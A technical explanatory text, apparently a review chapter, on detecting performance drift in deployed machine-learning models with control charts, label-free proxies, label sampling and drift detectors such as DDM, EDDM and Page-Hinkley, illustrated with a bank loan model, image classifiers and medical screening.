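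A long ARL0 requires many simulated copies. If the bank updated the chart after every borrower and wanted one false alarm a year, α would be about 1 in 69,000, which is too small to estimate with 5,000 copies. The bank would do better to treat each day as one time step with 200 cases. Then α is about 1 in 343, and about 15 of the 5,000 copies exceed the limit each day.

### An image classifier meets birds and planes

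Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images of ten types of object. The network's raw confidence scores were badly calibrated. On the 10,000 test images, the best correction was δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, which turns a score of 99% into a probability of 66%. A chart of the raw scores rose immediately, so the researchers corrected the scores before monitoring.

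The first run used a network trained on all ten types. The researchers corrected its scores with 2,500 images and monitored the other 7,500. The chart raised no alarm. This was the likely result, because a calibrated model would produce a false alarm in only about 7% of such runs with α set at 0.00001.

For the second run, the researchers left all birds and planes out of the training and correction data. The first 3,500 monitored images also contained no birds or planes, and the chart again raised no alarm. From image 3,501 on, half of the images were birds or planes, and the chart signaled at image 3,533, after 33 images of the new mix.

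That is fast, but the conditions were favourable. The new types arrived all at once and made up half the stream, and the images used for the correction came from the same test collection as the monitored ones. Franck and colleagues expect a longer wait if new types appear only now and then. The limit was also imprecise, because with 100,000 simulated copies and α = 0.00001, only one copy on average exceeds it at each step. The study did not run an error chart for comparison, and the error rate probably rose too, since the new objects were not in the network's training data. The result is therefore evidence that the chart can detect a loss of calibration quickly, but not that an error chart would have missed it.

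Charts tuned to an upward shift (δ = 2) or to overconfidence (γ = ½) detected the new types, but charts tuned to a downward shift (δ = ½) or to underconfidence (γ = 2) raised no alarm. An analyst who doesn't know which change to expect can run all four charts, with a smaller α for each to limit the combined false-alarm rate.

### What can each chart miss?

A model can stay calibrated overall while the relation between inputs and outcome changes. In the earlier example, the missed-payment rate rose to 15% among the self-employed and fell to 5% among the salaried. If the model gives every borrower a 10% risk, its predictions still match the overall rate, so a calibration CUSUM won't detect the change. A score chart will detect it if job type is one of the model's inputs, because the scores for the job-type coefficient no longer average zero.

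| Change | Error chart | Calibration CUSUM | Score chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recession in the opening example | no | yes | yes |
| Risk moves from 10% to 15% for one half of borrowers and to 5% for the other, all with a predicted risk of 10% | no | no | yes, if the model has a parameter for the difference |
| The same, but the two halves differ only in something the model doesn't record | no | no | no |

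The score chart is more sensitive for a logistic regression or a small neural network, and its components help explain an alarm. Franck and colleagues consider it less practical for networks whose thousands of parameters have no clear meaning. Their chart works with any model that gives probabilities, including tree-based models, which have no scores. They did not test the two charts against each other.

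A bank with a tree-based model could still detect the change among the self-employed by running a separate calibration CUSUM for each type of job. It would have to choose the groups in advance and accept either more false alarms or higher limits. This also works for a characteristic the model doesn't use, as long as the bank records it.

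## How can limits be set when the true labels are late or missing?

The charts described so far need the true outcome of each prediction, and the bank has to wait 90 days for it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait in such systems at one to six months. For some models, nobody ever records the outcome. When outcomes are late or missing, an analyst can chart a proxy statistic that doesn't require labels, such as the average income of applicants or the model's confidence.

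### What no chart can detect without labels

Suppose the inputs keep their distribution and only the relation between inputs and outcome changes. No label-free chart can detect this, and the proof is short. Such a chart uses only the inputs X₁, X₂, … and the model's predictions, which are themselves functions of the inputs. Whether it has raised an alarm by time t therefore depends only on whether the inputs so far fall in some set Aₜ, which the analyst fixes by choosing the chart and its limit. If the inputs have the same joint distribution with and without the change, then

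P(alarm by t, with the change) = P((X₁, …, Xₜ) ∈ Aₜ) = P(alarm by t, without the change)

for every t. The run lengths have the same distribution in both cases, so ARL1 equals ARL0. Adding random numbers to the chart doesn't help, because they carry no information about the outcomes.

In the earlier example, missed payments doubled among the self-employed and the model's error rate rose from 10% to 15%. If the same kinds of people keep applying, a label-free chart with an ARL0 of 343 days will take 343 days on average to raise an alarm, just as it would have without the change.

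In *One or two things we know about concept drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) call concept drift "real drift" and input drift "virtual drift". They note that only virtual drift is relevant when there are no labels.

How much this matters depends on the task. When a camera inspects welds, the picture usually shows whether a weld is defective, so most problems come from changes in the pictures. In lending, the same application can mean a 10% risk one year and a 20% risk the next. A recession may also change who applies, which a label-free chart can detect, but the size of that change may not indicate how much the risk has changed. The 2026 paper on risk decisions argues that a combination of proxies can still detect deterioration reliably outside such blind spots, and that users should document them as boundaries of what monitoring can guarantee.

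### What does a limit on a proxy control?

An analyst can set the limit for a proxy from a baseline period, as for any other chart. The resulting ARL0 is the average wait for an alarm while the proxy's distribution stays the same, so the limit does not control how often the chart gives an alarm when the error rate is unchanged.

In the earlier example, salaried borrowers grow from half to 80% of the total, and the model's error rate falls from 10% to 7%. With 200 borrowers a day, a p-chart of the share of self-employed borrowers has a lower limit of 39.4%, so it would signal at once when that share drops to 20%. The alarm would correctly indicate a change in the mix of borrowers, even though the model is making fewer errors than before.

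The effect of a shift also depends on the model. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) give an example in which two classifiers have learned from different features of the same data, and the same shift leaves one unharmed but makes the other useless. A chart that ignores the classifier cannot distinguish between the two cases.

A little algebra shows what a good proxy needs. Suppose the proxy flags a share a of the wrong predictions and a share b of the right ones. If the error rate is e, the total share flagged is

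b + (a − b)e.

If a proxy flags a fraction a of wrong predictions and a fraction b of correct ones, a rise of five percentage points in the error rate raises the flagged share by only 5(a − b) points. If b rises because correct predictions start to look unusual, more predictions get flagged even if the error rate hasn't changed. A good proxy has a large a and a small b, and both stay the same when the data change.

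### Distance from the training data

The simplest proxies are the inputs themselves. For example, the bank could plot average income on an individuals chart. Images need a more elaborate proxy, because a single pixel means little. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, charted how far each medical image was from the training images.

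1. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features.
2. The analyst averages the features of the training images to get a reference point.
3. For every image, the analyst calculates the cosine similarity between its features and the reference point, which is 1 when both lists of numbers point in the same direction.
4. The limits are three standard deviations on either side of the training images' mean similarity.

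In one simulation, a hospital received 100 CT images a day. The share showing the body sliced in the wrong direction was at most 1% in the first month and 3–5% in the second. A CUSUM of the daily average similarity signaled two days after the change. A three-standard-deviation chart of the same averages signaled on day 37, and then the averages went back inside its limits.

The chart is useful only if the model makes more errors on images unlike its training data. This is a safe assumption if someone feeds a knee X-ray to a model that looks for pneumonia, but less safe if patients gradually get older. The study charted only inputs and didn't measure whether any diagnostic model's error rate rose.

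The CT results also depended heavily on the features. The limits caught 98% of the incorrect slices when the features came from a network trained on labelled examples of both correct and incorrect slices, but 1.4% when the network was trained without such labels. An analyst who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect can't prepare labelled examples of it.

Even with the better features, about 15% of correct slices fell outside the limits. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one ninth (11%) of any distribution can be more than three standard deviations from its mean, so the new images can't have had the same distribution of similarities as the training images. A likely reason is that the network fits its training images more closely than new ones. It is safer to set these limits from held-out data, as with a baseline error rate.

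### Charts of a network's embeddings

*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) charts a network's embeddings, the values in one of its last layers before the output. The paper tests this on a classifier of small colour photographs, using an embedding of 16 numbers for each image. Each new image's rank is the share of training images in its predicted class that lie at least as far from the centre of that class. A rank of 5% or less raises an alarm, so the intended false-alarm rate is 5% per image. The method assumes that wrongly classified images lie near the edge of their predicted class.

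Between 30% and 54% of 10,000 new images of the same ten types raised an alarm, depending on the settings. Some of these alarms were useful, since the network misclassified about a tenth of the images and about 92% of those raised an alarm. But 25–49% of the correctly classified images also raised one. The researchers had built the reference group from the training images the network was most confident about, so an ordinary image could easily look unusual by comparison.

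With one of the better settings, the chart flagged 84% of the wrong predictions and 26% of the right ones. About one in four flagged images was misclassified, compared with one in ten overall, so a flag is only weak evidence that a particular image was misclassified. An analyst could still chart the daily share of flagged images, using a baseline of 32% instead of the intended 5%.

If the bank had a proxy with the same values, a = 0.84 and b = 0.26, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would raise the flagged share from 31.8% to 34.7%. With 200 predictions a day, a p-chart of the flagged share would take about 50 days to signal, and a CUSUM tuned to this rise about ten. With immediate labels, a p-chart of the error rate would take 3.3 days and a tuned CUSUM 2.3 days. But the bank's labels arrive 90 days late, so even this weak proxy would give an earlier warning, provided a and b didn't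 change.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It usually does this well for images like its training data and badly for unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as a proxy for classification error. This assumes that images that are hard to rebuild are also hard to classify.

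Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, applied this to a factory camera that checks laser welds. The chart plots the average reconstruction error of 50 images, and its limit is three standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation is that of the 50-image averages, which vary only about a seventh as much as the errors of single images.

To test the chart, Mascha shifted and rotated the images by random amounts, as if the camera had moved, and reset them after every alarm. Without resets, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over good and defective welds, was 63.5%. Four resets at fixed intervals raised it to 84.9%, and four resets prompted by the chart raised it to 96.2%. Charting the classifier's uncertainty instead gave the same accuracy but prompted 14 resets.

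The proxy worked well here because a misplaced camera affects both reconstruction and classification. A harmless new reflection on the metal might affect only the reconstruction. A tiny defect might affect only the classification, so Mascha used a measure of reconstruction error that is sensitive to small details.

### Can the model's own probabilities show its error rate?

Other proxies come from the model's output. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists several, including the model's confidence and how often it predicts each class. Sethi and Kantardzic chart the share of cases in the region where the classifier is uncertain. The bank could chart the share of borrowers with a predicted risk between 40% and 60%. If that share is normally 5%, the p-chart's upper limit for 200 borrowers is 9.6%. Such a chart assumes that drift moves cases towards the boundary between the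 classes. If drift instead makes the model confident in wrong predictions, the share of uncertain cases may stay the same or fall.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the analyst can also estimate the error rate. A borrower's predicted risk of missing a payment is p. If p is below 50%, the model predicts payment and is wrong with probability p. If p is above 50%, it predicts a missed payment and is wrong with probability 1 − p. The expected error rate is the average of these error probabilities across borrowers. The table shows five borrowers, first with calibrated predictions and then after the true odds of a missed payment have doubled for everyone.

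| Predicted risk | Prediction | Estimated chance of error | True risk after the odds double | True chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | payment | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | payment | 10% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 20% | payment | 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | payment | 40% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 70% | missed payment | 30% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Average | | 21% | | 27% |

The estimate is still 21% after the change because it depends only on the model's probabilities, which are the same as before. The true error rate is now 27%.

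While the model stays calibrated, however, this chart can detect some changes faster than a chart of real errors. The bank's model, for example, has three groups of borrowers, with risks of 60%, 20% and 5%. Its estimated error rate averages 10% a day with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the actual rate, because the estimate doesn't depend on how each loan turns out. The upper limit is 12.3%. If the number of borrowers with high debt doubles from 20 to 40 a day, replacing low-risk borrowers, and the risk in each group stays the same, the error rate rises to 13.5%. The chart of estimated errors will probably signal on the first day, while the p-chart of real errors will need about eight days of outcomes, after the 90-day wait.

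The analyst first needs labels to check that the model is calibrated. In Franck and colleagues' experiment with photographs, a raw score of 99% corresponded to a probability of about 66%, so an estimate based on that score would have put the chance of error at 1% instead of about 34%.

### A second model that predicts errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the monitored model's errors from the inputs. This can be easier than predicting the outcome, because the second model only needs to recognise the kinds of cases the monitored model gets wrong. In their experiments, the second model was still not very accurate; on four data sets it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. They therefore use it only to separate high-error cases from the rest. Using labelled data, they choose a threshold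 that flags as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of false flags below a maximum, such as 20%.

The method then tracks the share of predictions that are flagged. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 10% of its baseline predictions, and the second model also flags 10% of all predictions. Real errors account for 8 percentage points of that flagged share, and false flags account for the other 2. Later, the flagged share rises to 15%. If false flags still account for no more than 2 points, at least 13% of all predictions are now wrong. The method raises an alarm when the estimated increase in the error rate exceeds a chosen tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error in both periods.

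Amoukou and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, but only if the share of false flags is never higher on average than in the baseline data. If false flags at the bank rose from two points to seven, the flagged share would also reach 15% with no more errors than before, and without labels the bank couldn't tell this from a real rise in errors.

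The assumption held in only about half of the shifts they studied. In the other half, the excess of false flags was often below one percentage point, which they consider small compared with their maximum false-alarm probability of 20%. The excess is better compared with the rise in errors that the user wants to detect. The allowance for sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, so even an excess of one point can eventually cause a false alarm if the tolerance is zero. A user should set the tolerance above the largest excess that seems plausible.

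This guarantee also doesn't ensure that the method detects real problems. In a test on US census data, the researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to other states and later years. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts.

### Disagreement between similar models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between classifiers in place of labels. Its method, D3M, trains a network with a partly random last layer, so that each random draw gives a slightly different classifier. For a batch of new cases, D3M draws many classifiers, finds the one that disagrees most often with the main model, and charts its rate of disagreement. Repeating this on many batches of familiar, held-out data gives a baseline distribution, and the limit is the value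 that only a share α of that distribution exceeds.

The method assumes that the classifiers disagree more where the main model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method works under certain conditions on the shift, but disagreement can also rise for harmless reasons. Amoukou and colleagues describe a classifier that stays perfectly accurate when its inputs move to a new region. Another classifier may agree with it on the old data but not in the new region, so a monitor based on disagreement could raise a false alarm.

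Most of the tests used α = 0.10. If the bank ran such a test every day, it would get a false alarm about every ten days. To get only one a year, it would have to set α to about 0.003 and would need thousands of baseline batches to estimate the limit. The detection rate also varied when the researchers repeated the whole procedure. With batches of 50 heart patients from other hospitals, D3M detected the deterioration 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

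### How many labels does a random sample need?

Sometimes true labels are available immediately but cost money. Suppose the bank has another model that sorts thousands of incoming documents a day and normally gets 10% wrong. A clerk can check any document in a minute, so the bank can label a random sample and chart the model's errors in it. This method requires no assumption about a proxy, and the chart can detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

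For a single check, the number of labels needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ is approximately

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where z₁ sets the false-alarm probability and z₂ the chance of detection. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% with 90% probability, the bank needs about 360 labels if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (z₁ = 1.645, z₂ = 1.282). With a three-standard-deviation limit (z₁ = 3), it needs about 740.

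For continuous monitoring, a Bernoulli CUSUM usually needs fewer labels. The next table gives approximate averages for a chart with a false alarm about every 343 days.

| Labels per day | Limit h | Labels until an alarm after a rise to 15% | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 180 | 35 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 230 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 280 | 14 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 350 | 7 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 460 | 2.3 |

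The number of labels needed to chart the overall error rate doesn't depend on how many documents arrive each day. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that labelling is impractical for large streams, using the example of a model that looks for hate speech in 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them would cost $50,000 a day at a dollar for 50 tweets. At the same price, a chart that uses 20 labels a day would cost 40 cents a day. Detecting smaller changes or monitoring many topics separately would require more labels.

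The sample has to be random. If the clerk checks only documents that customers complain about, the error rate in the sample will depend on who complains. The clerk can check more of the uncertain predictions as long as the analyst knows each document's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

Unlabelled cases can make a small sample more precise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to supply guessed labels and correct its bias with the true ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

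error rate by guessed labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by guessed labels) on the labelled cases.

Suppose guessed labels give an estimated error rate of 12% on 3,000 unlabelled documents. On 200 labelled documents, the guessed labels give 11%, but the true labels give 16%. Adding this 5-point difference to the 12% gives a combined estimate of 17%. This estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are poor, because the labelled documents show how wrong the guesses are on average.

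How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the true errors and the errors calculated from the guessed labels. With n labelled cases, N unlabelled cases and the best weighting of the guesses, the variance falls by a fraction ρ²N/(N + n). With 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23%, as if the bank had 1.3 times as many labels. A correlation of 0.8 has the same effect as about 2.5 times as many labels.

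In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, Zhang, Cai and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step. The average error rate crossed the acceptable level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a chart of the labelled images alone raised one at about step 800. A label-free method raised no alarm during the test. The true labels therefore made more difference than the guessed labels for the unlabelled images, which shortened the delay by about a fifth.

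### Charting labels that arrive late

Paying for labels won't help with the bank's loan model, because nobody can know today who will miss a payment next month. The bank can still chart errors as the outcomes arrive, but it will learn of a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% only after about 93 days. By then the model will have made more than 18,000 predictions at the higher rate, including over 900 errors due to the change.

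Most of the delay is unavoidable, so the bank can reduce false alarms without adding much to it. Raising the alarm level from 33 errors to 36 lengthens the total delay from 93 days to 97 and increases the average wait for a false alarm from about one year to seven.

The bank should group outcomes by the date of the prediction, not the date the outcome became known. If a borrower misses a payment on day 20, the bank knows the outcome that day, but it must wait until after day 90 to be sure that a borrower has paid on time throughout. If the analyst calculates an error rate for last month's borrowers from only the known outcomes, all of those outcomes will be missed payments.

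Early outcomes are useful if every group of borrowers is compared at the same time after borrowing. Suppose the model predicts that everyone will pay, but 10% of borrowers miss a payment within 90 days, including 4% who do so within the first 30. The bank can chart the 30-day rate and raise an alarm when at least 17 borrowers in a group of 200 have missed a payment. This gives a false alarm about every 330 days. If missed payments become one and a half times as common, the 30-day rate rises to 6%. The chart then signals after about 41 days, including the 30-day wait for outcomes, instead of the 93 days needed with the 90-day rate.

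The 30-day rate is also a proxy, but a closer one than income or confidence because it contains part of the outcome. It can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome if the change affects early payments. If the bank starts offering every borrower a payment-free first month, the early rate will fall to zero whatever happens later.

### Does late ground truth rule out control charts?

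In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) call control charts unsuitable for this purpose. They note that the charts usually rely on a true value that becomes known soon after the prediction, but whether a woman had cancer may become clear only much later.

As the objection says, a chart can't warn promptly of missed cancers. Random sampling wouldn't help much, because a few hundred screening exams would include only a handful of cancers. But a hospital can still chart errors once the outcomes are known, as long as it compares each month's exams after the same length of follow-up. Biopsy results come sooner, usually within weeks, so the hospital could also chart how many of the biopsies after a high score find cancer. The software may influence who gets a biopsy, which complicates such a chart.

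Aguilar and colleagues' alternative is also very close to a control chart of a proxy. The software gives each exam a score from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it looks. They compare the distribution of scores at each centre with a reference distribution from tests before release by correlating the heights of the ten bars in the two histograms. A correlation below 0.95 calls for an investigation. They applied this method to 36,581 records from four US centres, month by month and over the whole period.

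They chose the limit of 0.95 by comparing matching and mismatched distributions, not to obtain a particular ARL0. When they deliberately used the reference for the wrong brand of scanner, the correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.83, so the method can detect a gross mismatch, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. At one centre the lowest monthly correlation was 0.923, which should have led to an investigation under the 0.95 rule, yet they conclude that the software behaved as expected.

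The correlation can also stay high after a dangerous change, because it depends mostly on the most common scores. Suppose the shares of exams with scores from 1 to 10 are normally 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 2%. If a fault then gives a score of 1 to half the exams at each of the three highest scores, the correlation with the reference is still 0.998, even though the software marks only half as many exams as highly suspicious. Aguilar and colleagues recognise that such shifts could lead to missed cancers and add a second measure of how far the scores have moved, but they set no alarm limit for it.

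An ordinary p-chart of the share of exams with a score of 8 or more would detect this fault better. With 400 exams a month and a baseline of 7%, the chart would signal if 12 or fewer exams in a month had such a score. If the share fell to 3.5%, the chart would take about three months on average to signal. Neither method would detect a fault that gave low scores to cancers and high scores to an equal number of harmless spots, because the distribution of scores would not change.

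## How do drift detectors from machine learning differ from control charts?

Data-stream researchers took sigma limits, moving averages and the CUSUM from quality control for their drift detectors. They made many of their changes to these methods because their main aim was to decide when a model should relearn, rather than when a person should investigate.

### Monitoring a model that keeps learning

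The bank's model stays the same until someone replaces it, but researchers designed most drift detectors for online learning, in which a model updates itself as labels arrive. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) outline the usual procedure in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. The software predicts each new case and updates a statistic with the result. If the statistic crosses a threshold, the software retrains the model on recent cases without anyone looking for the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) calls this an implicit contract, in which detection triggers retraining.

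A false alarm therefore does different harm in each setting. At the bank, people may stop taking alarms seriously after several false ones. In an online system, a false alarm wastes computing time and throws away good training data, so the new model may be worse than the old one until it has seen enough cases. A missed change matters less in an online system, because the model keeps learning and partly corrects itself, whereas the bank's model stays wrong until someone acts.

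A learning model also has no steady error rate to use as a baseline. Its error rate falls as it learns and restarts at an unknown level after each retraining. Detectors therefore usually estimate the baseline while they run.

The inventors of drift detectors also evaluated them differently from control charts. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) reported how accurate a model was after retraining, not an average run length. One of its tests used half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. On the final day's 48 records, a decision tree trained only on the 3,836 latest records, which the detector had selected, made 5 errors (10.4%). A tree trained on the last year's data made 6 (12.5%), and one trained on all earlier data made 9 (18.7%). A test on a whole week is more informative because it has more records, and the error rates there were 19.9%,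 24.7% and 23.5% respectively. Nobody knows whether or when the market changed, so the test can show that the detector chose useful training data but not that its alarms were correct.

### DDM measures from the lowest error rate so far

The detector in that test was DDM, the Drift Detection Method. It stores the number of predictions since the last restart, i, and the share of them that were wrong, pᵢ. From these it calculates the standard deviation

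sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

It also keeps the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from the moment when their sum was lowest, pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. After more than 30 predictions, it compares the current sum with two levels:

- warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ
- drift if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its first 1,000 predictions and the sum is at its lowest at that point. Then pₘᵢₙ is 10% and sₘᵢₙ is 0.95%, so the warning level is 11.90% and the drift level is 12.85%. Suppose the error rate then rises to 15% and, for simplicity, errors arrive at exactly that rate.

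| Predictions | Errors | pᵢ | sᵢ | pᵢ + sᵢ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.00% | 0.95% | 10.95% | new minimum |
| 1,200 | 130 | 10.83% | 0.90% | 11.73% | none |
| 1,300 | 145 | 11.15% | 0.87% | 12.03% | warning |
| 1,500 | 175 | 11.67% | 0.83% | 12.50% | warning |
| 1,700 | 205 | 12.06% | 0.79% | 12.85% | drift |

The warning begins about 255 predictions after the change, and the drift signal comes after about 700. As in ECDD, the warning marks where the new training data begin, so DDM trains a new model on the roughly 450 cases that arrived between the two signals and then resets its counts.

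The three-sigma level is less strict than its name suggests because the left-hand side already includes one standard deviation. In the example, DDM signals drift when pᵢ is only 2.2 standard deviations above the minimum. Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence. Those figures would apply to a single comparison with a value fixed in advance, but DDM repeats its comparison after every prediction and uses the lowest value so far as its reference.

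Using the minimum as the reference makes sense for a model that is learning. Theory predicts that its error rate will fall while the data stay stable, so a rise above the lowest point suggests a change. A fixed model's error rate isn't expected to fall, so its lowest running average mostly reflects good luck. In a 2009 study of DDM, *Using Control Charts for Detecting Concept Change in Streaming Data*, Ludmila Kuncheva objected that the minimum can come from very early in the stream, which makes it an arbitrary reference.

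For example, if the bank's model makes only one error in its first 40 predictions, pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ are both about 2.5%, and the drift level is 9.9%. This is below the model's true error rate of 10%, so DDM is bound to raise a false alarm eventually. The chance of at most one error in the first 40 predictions is about 8%. If the first 30 predictions contain no errors, pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ are both zero, and the next error raises an alarm. The chance of such an error-free start is about 4% for a model with a 10% error rate, but more than 50% for a model with a 2% error rate.

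A long stable period causes the opposite problem, because pᵢ is an average over everything since the last restart and each new error changes it less as the period grows. With 10,000 stable predictions before the rise to 15%, the drift signal takes about 1,400 predictions instead of 700, and with 100,000 it takes about 4,000. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline doesn't slow down like this. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes DDM's loss of sensitivity, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists RDDM, a later version designed to fix it. RDDM discards the oldest results when a stable period becomes very long.

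### Is the distance between errors better than the error rate?

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method of 2006, counts how many predictions separate one error from the next. It stores the average distance p′, the standard deviation of the distances s′, and the highest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached. The distances shrink when errors become more frequent, so EDDM gives a warning when p′ + 2s′ falls below 95% of its highest value and signals drift when it falls below 90%. As with DDM, the cases since the warning help train the next model.

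Kuncheva argued that tracking the distances between errors adds little to tracking the error rate. If errors are independent and each prediction is wrong with probability p, the distances follow a geometric distribution with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. Both depend only on p. At an error rate of 10%, for example, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 9.5. The list of distances contains the same information as the list of right and wrong predictions, because each can be reconstructed from the other.

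EDDM's supporters rely more on its results than on theory. Khan and Sadaoui consider it better than DDM for gradual changes and worse for sudden ones, and they warn that noise makes it prone to false alarms. This doesn't contradict Kuncheva, because two methods that use the same information can still perform differently if their thresholds differ. For the bank, the average distance between errors falls to 90% of its original value when the error rate rises from 10% to only 11.1%. EDDM applies the same 90% threshold however many errors it has seen, whereas DDM's levels depend on the amount of data. After 100 errors, the standard error of the average distance is still about 9.5% of its value, so a 10% fall is not unusual. Such a sensitive threshold would explain both the quicker response to gradual change and the false alarms.

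The two methods can also disagree when errors arrive in clusters. Suppose the average distance between errors falls from 10 to 9 while its standard deviation rises from 9.5 to 12, because the model now has bad days separated by good ones. The error rate has risen, but so has p′ + 2s′, from 29 to 33, so EDDM moves further from an alarm.

Measuring the distance between errors is still reasonable when errors are rare. Quality engineers use a g chart to do this, because a batch of ordinary size might contain no defects. The g chart sets its limits from the geometric distribution and a baseline period, not from a fixed percentage of the best value so far.

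### The Page-Hinkley test is a CUSUM

Drift researchers usually write the Page-Hinkley test as a running total and its lowest point. Let μ₀ be the baseline average and K the allowance. Each observation Xₜ contributes

Dₜ = Xₜ − μ₀ − K.

The method stores the total Sₜ = D₁ + … + Dₜ and its lowest value so far, Mₜ, starting from S₀ = 0. It signals when the distance between them, Uₜ = Sₜ − Mₜ, is greater than a limit H. The new lowest value is either the old one or the current total, so Mₜ = min(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ). Therefore

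Uₜ = Sₜ − min(Mₜ₋₁, Sₜ) = max(0, Sₜ − Mₜ₋₁).

Since Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + Dₜ, this is

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ₀ − K),

which is the CUSUM. A reset to zero in one version is a new lowest point in the other. The only possible difference comes at the start. Some versions, including the one that Franck and colleagues quote, take the minimum from the first observation instead of from zero, and until the total reaches a new low this can make U smaller by the size of the first step.

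Reviews of drift detection still tend to list the Page-Hinkley test and the CUSUM as separate methods. Wares, Isaacs and Elyan (2019), in *Data stream mining*, recommend the Page-Hinkley test for abrupt changes in signals and consider the CUSUM suitable for a wider range of stream applications. The two raise the same alarms when they use the same observations, baseline, allowance and limit, so any difference in performance must come from how people set them up.

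### When the baseline follows the data

Drift detectors usually have a different baseline from control charts, because most drift researchers use a running average for μ₀ instead of a fixed value. This weakens the test by an amount that depends on how long the stream was stable before the change.

Suppose the error rate rises from p₀ to p₀ + d after n stable predictions. After m more, the running average has on average risen by d × m/(n + m), so new errors exceed it by only

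d × n/(n + m).

If the allowance K is half of d, as is usual for a CUSUM, this excess falls below K once m is greater than n. After that, the sum tends to fall even though the error rate has not dropped.

With K = 0.025 and H = 14, the test is nearly the same as the bank's Bernoulli CUSUM on a different scale. If the baseline is fixed at 10% and the error rate rises to 15%, the sum grows by 0.025 per prediction on average and reaches the limit of 14 after about 560 predictions. If the baseline is instead a running average and the change comes after 1,000 predictions, the expected sum peaks at about 9.7 and then declines, so an alarm requires an unlucky run of errors. The expected sum reaches 14 only if the error rate was stable for at least about 1,450 predictions before the change.

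A slow change is even harder to detect. Suppose the bank's error rate is stable for ten days and then rises steadily from 10% to 15% over a year. With a fixed baseline, the excess passes the allowance halfway through the year, and the expected sum reaches the limit about a month later. With a running average, the excess passes the allowance only about ten days before the end of the year, and it shrinks again once the rate stops rising.

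Franck and colleagues point out that self-starting control charts usually leave the current observation out of the baseline, which they consider more reasonable. After the first few dozen predictions this makes very little difference, because including the current observation at prediction t only multiplies its distance from the average by (t − 1)/t, a reduction of 0.1% at the thousandth prediction. Most of the harm comes from the hundreds of earlier observations made since the change, which stay in the baseline even when the current one is left out.

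Some software adds a forgetting factor to the Page-Hinkley test to reduce the influence of old data, though Franck and colleagues find it unclear how this should work. In the Python library scikit-multiflow, the factor (0.9999 by default) multiplies the accumulated sum at each step but does not affect the running average. It therefore reduces the weight of past evidence of a change, but not the weight of old data in the baseline.

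A running average may be the only baseline available for a model that has just been retrained. When a fixed model has months of labelled results, the analyst has little reason to use a running average and can set μ₀ to the Phase I error rate.

### Comparing recent errors with older ones

STEPD, HDDM and ADWIN split the error stream into an older part and a newer part and test whether the averages of the two parts differ. The three detectors differ mainly in where they split the stream.

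STEPD splits the results at a fixed distance from the present, usually 30 predictions. *Detecting concept drift using statistical testing* (Nishida and Yamauchi, 2007) introduced it as a test of equal proportions. It stores the last 30 results and the totals for all earlier ones since the last restart. It then divides the difference between the two accuracies by its standard error, with a small correction because errors come in whole numbers, and gets a p-value from the normal distribution. The documentation of menelaus, a Python library, describes one p-value threshold for a warning and another for drift, both applied only if recent accuracy is lower. Common values are 0.05 and 0.003. After a drift signal, the model relearns from the cases stored since the warning.

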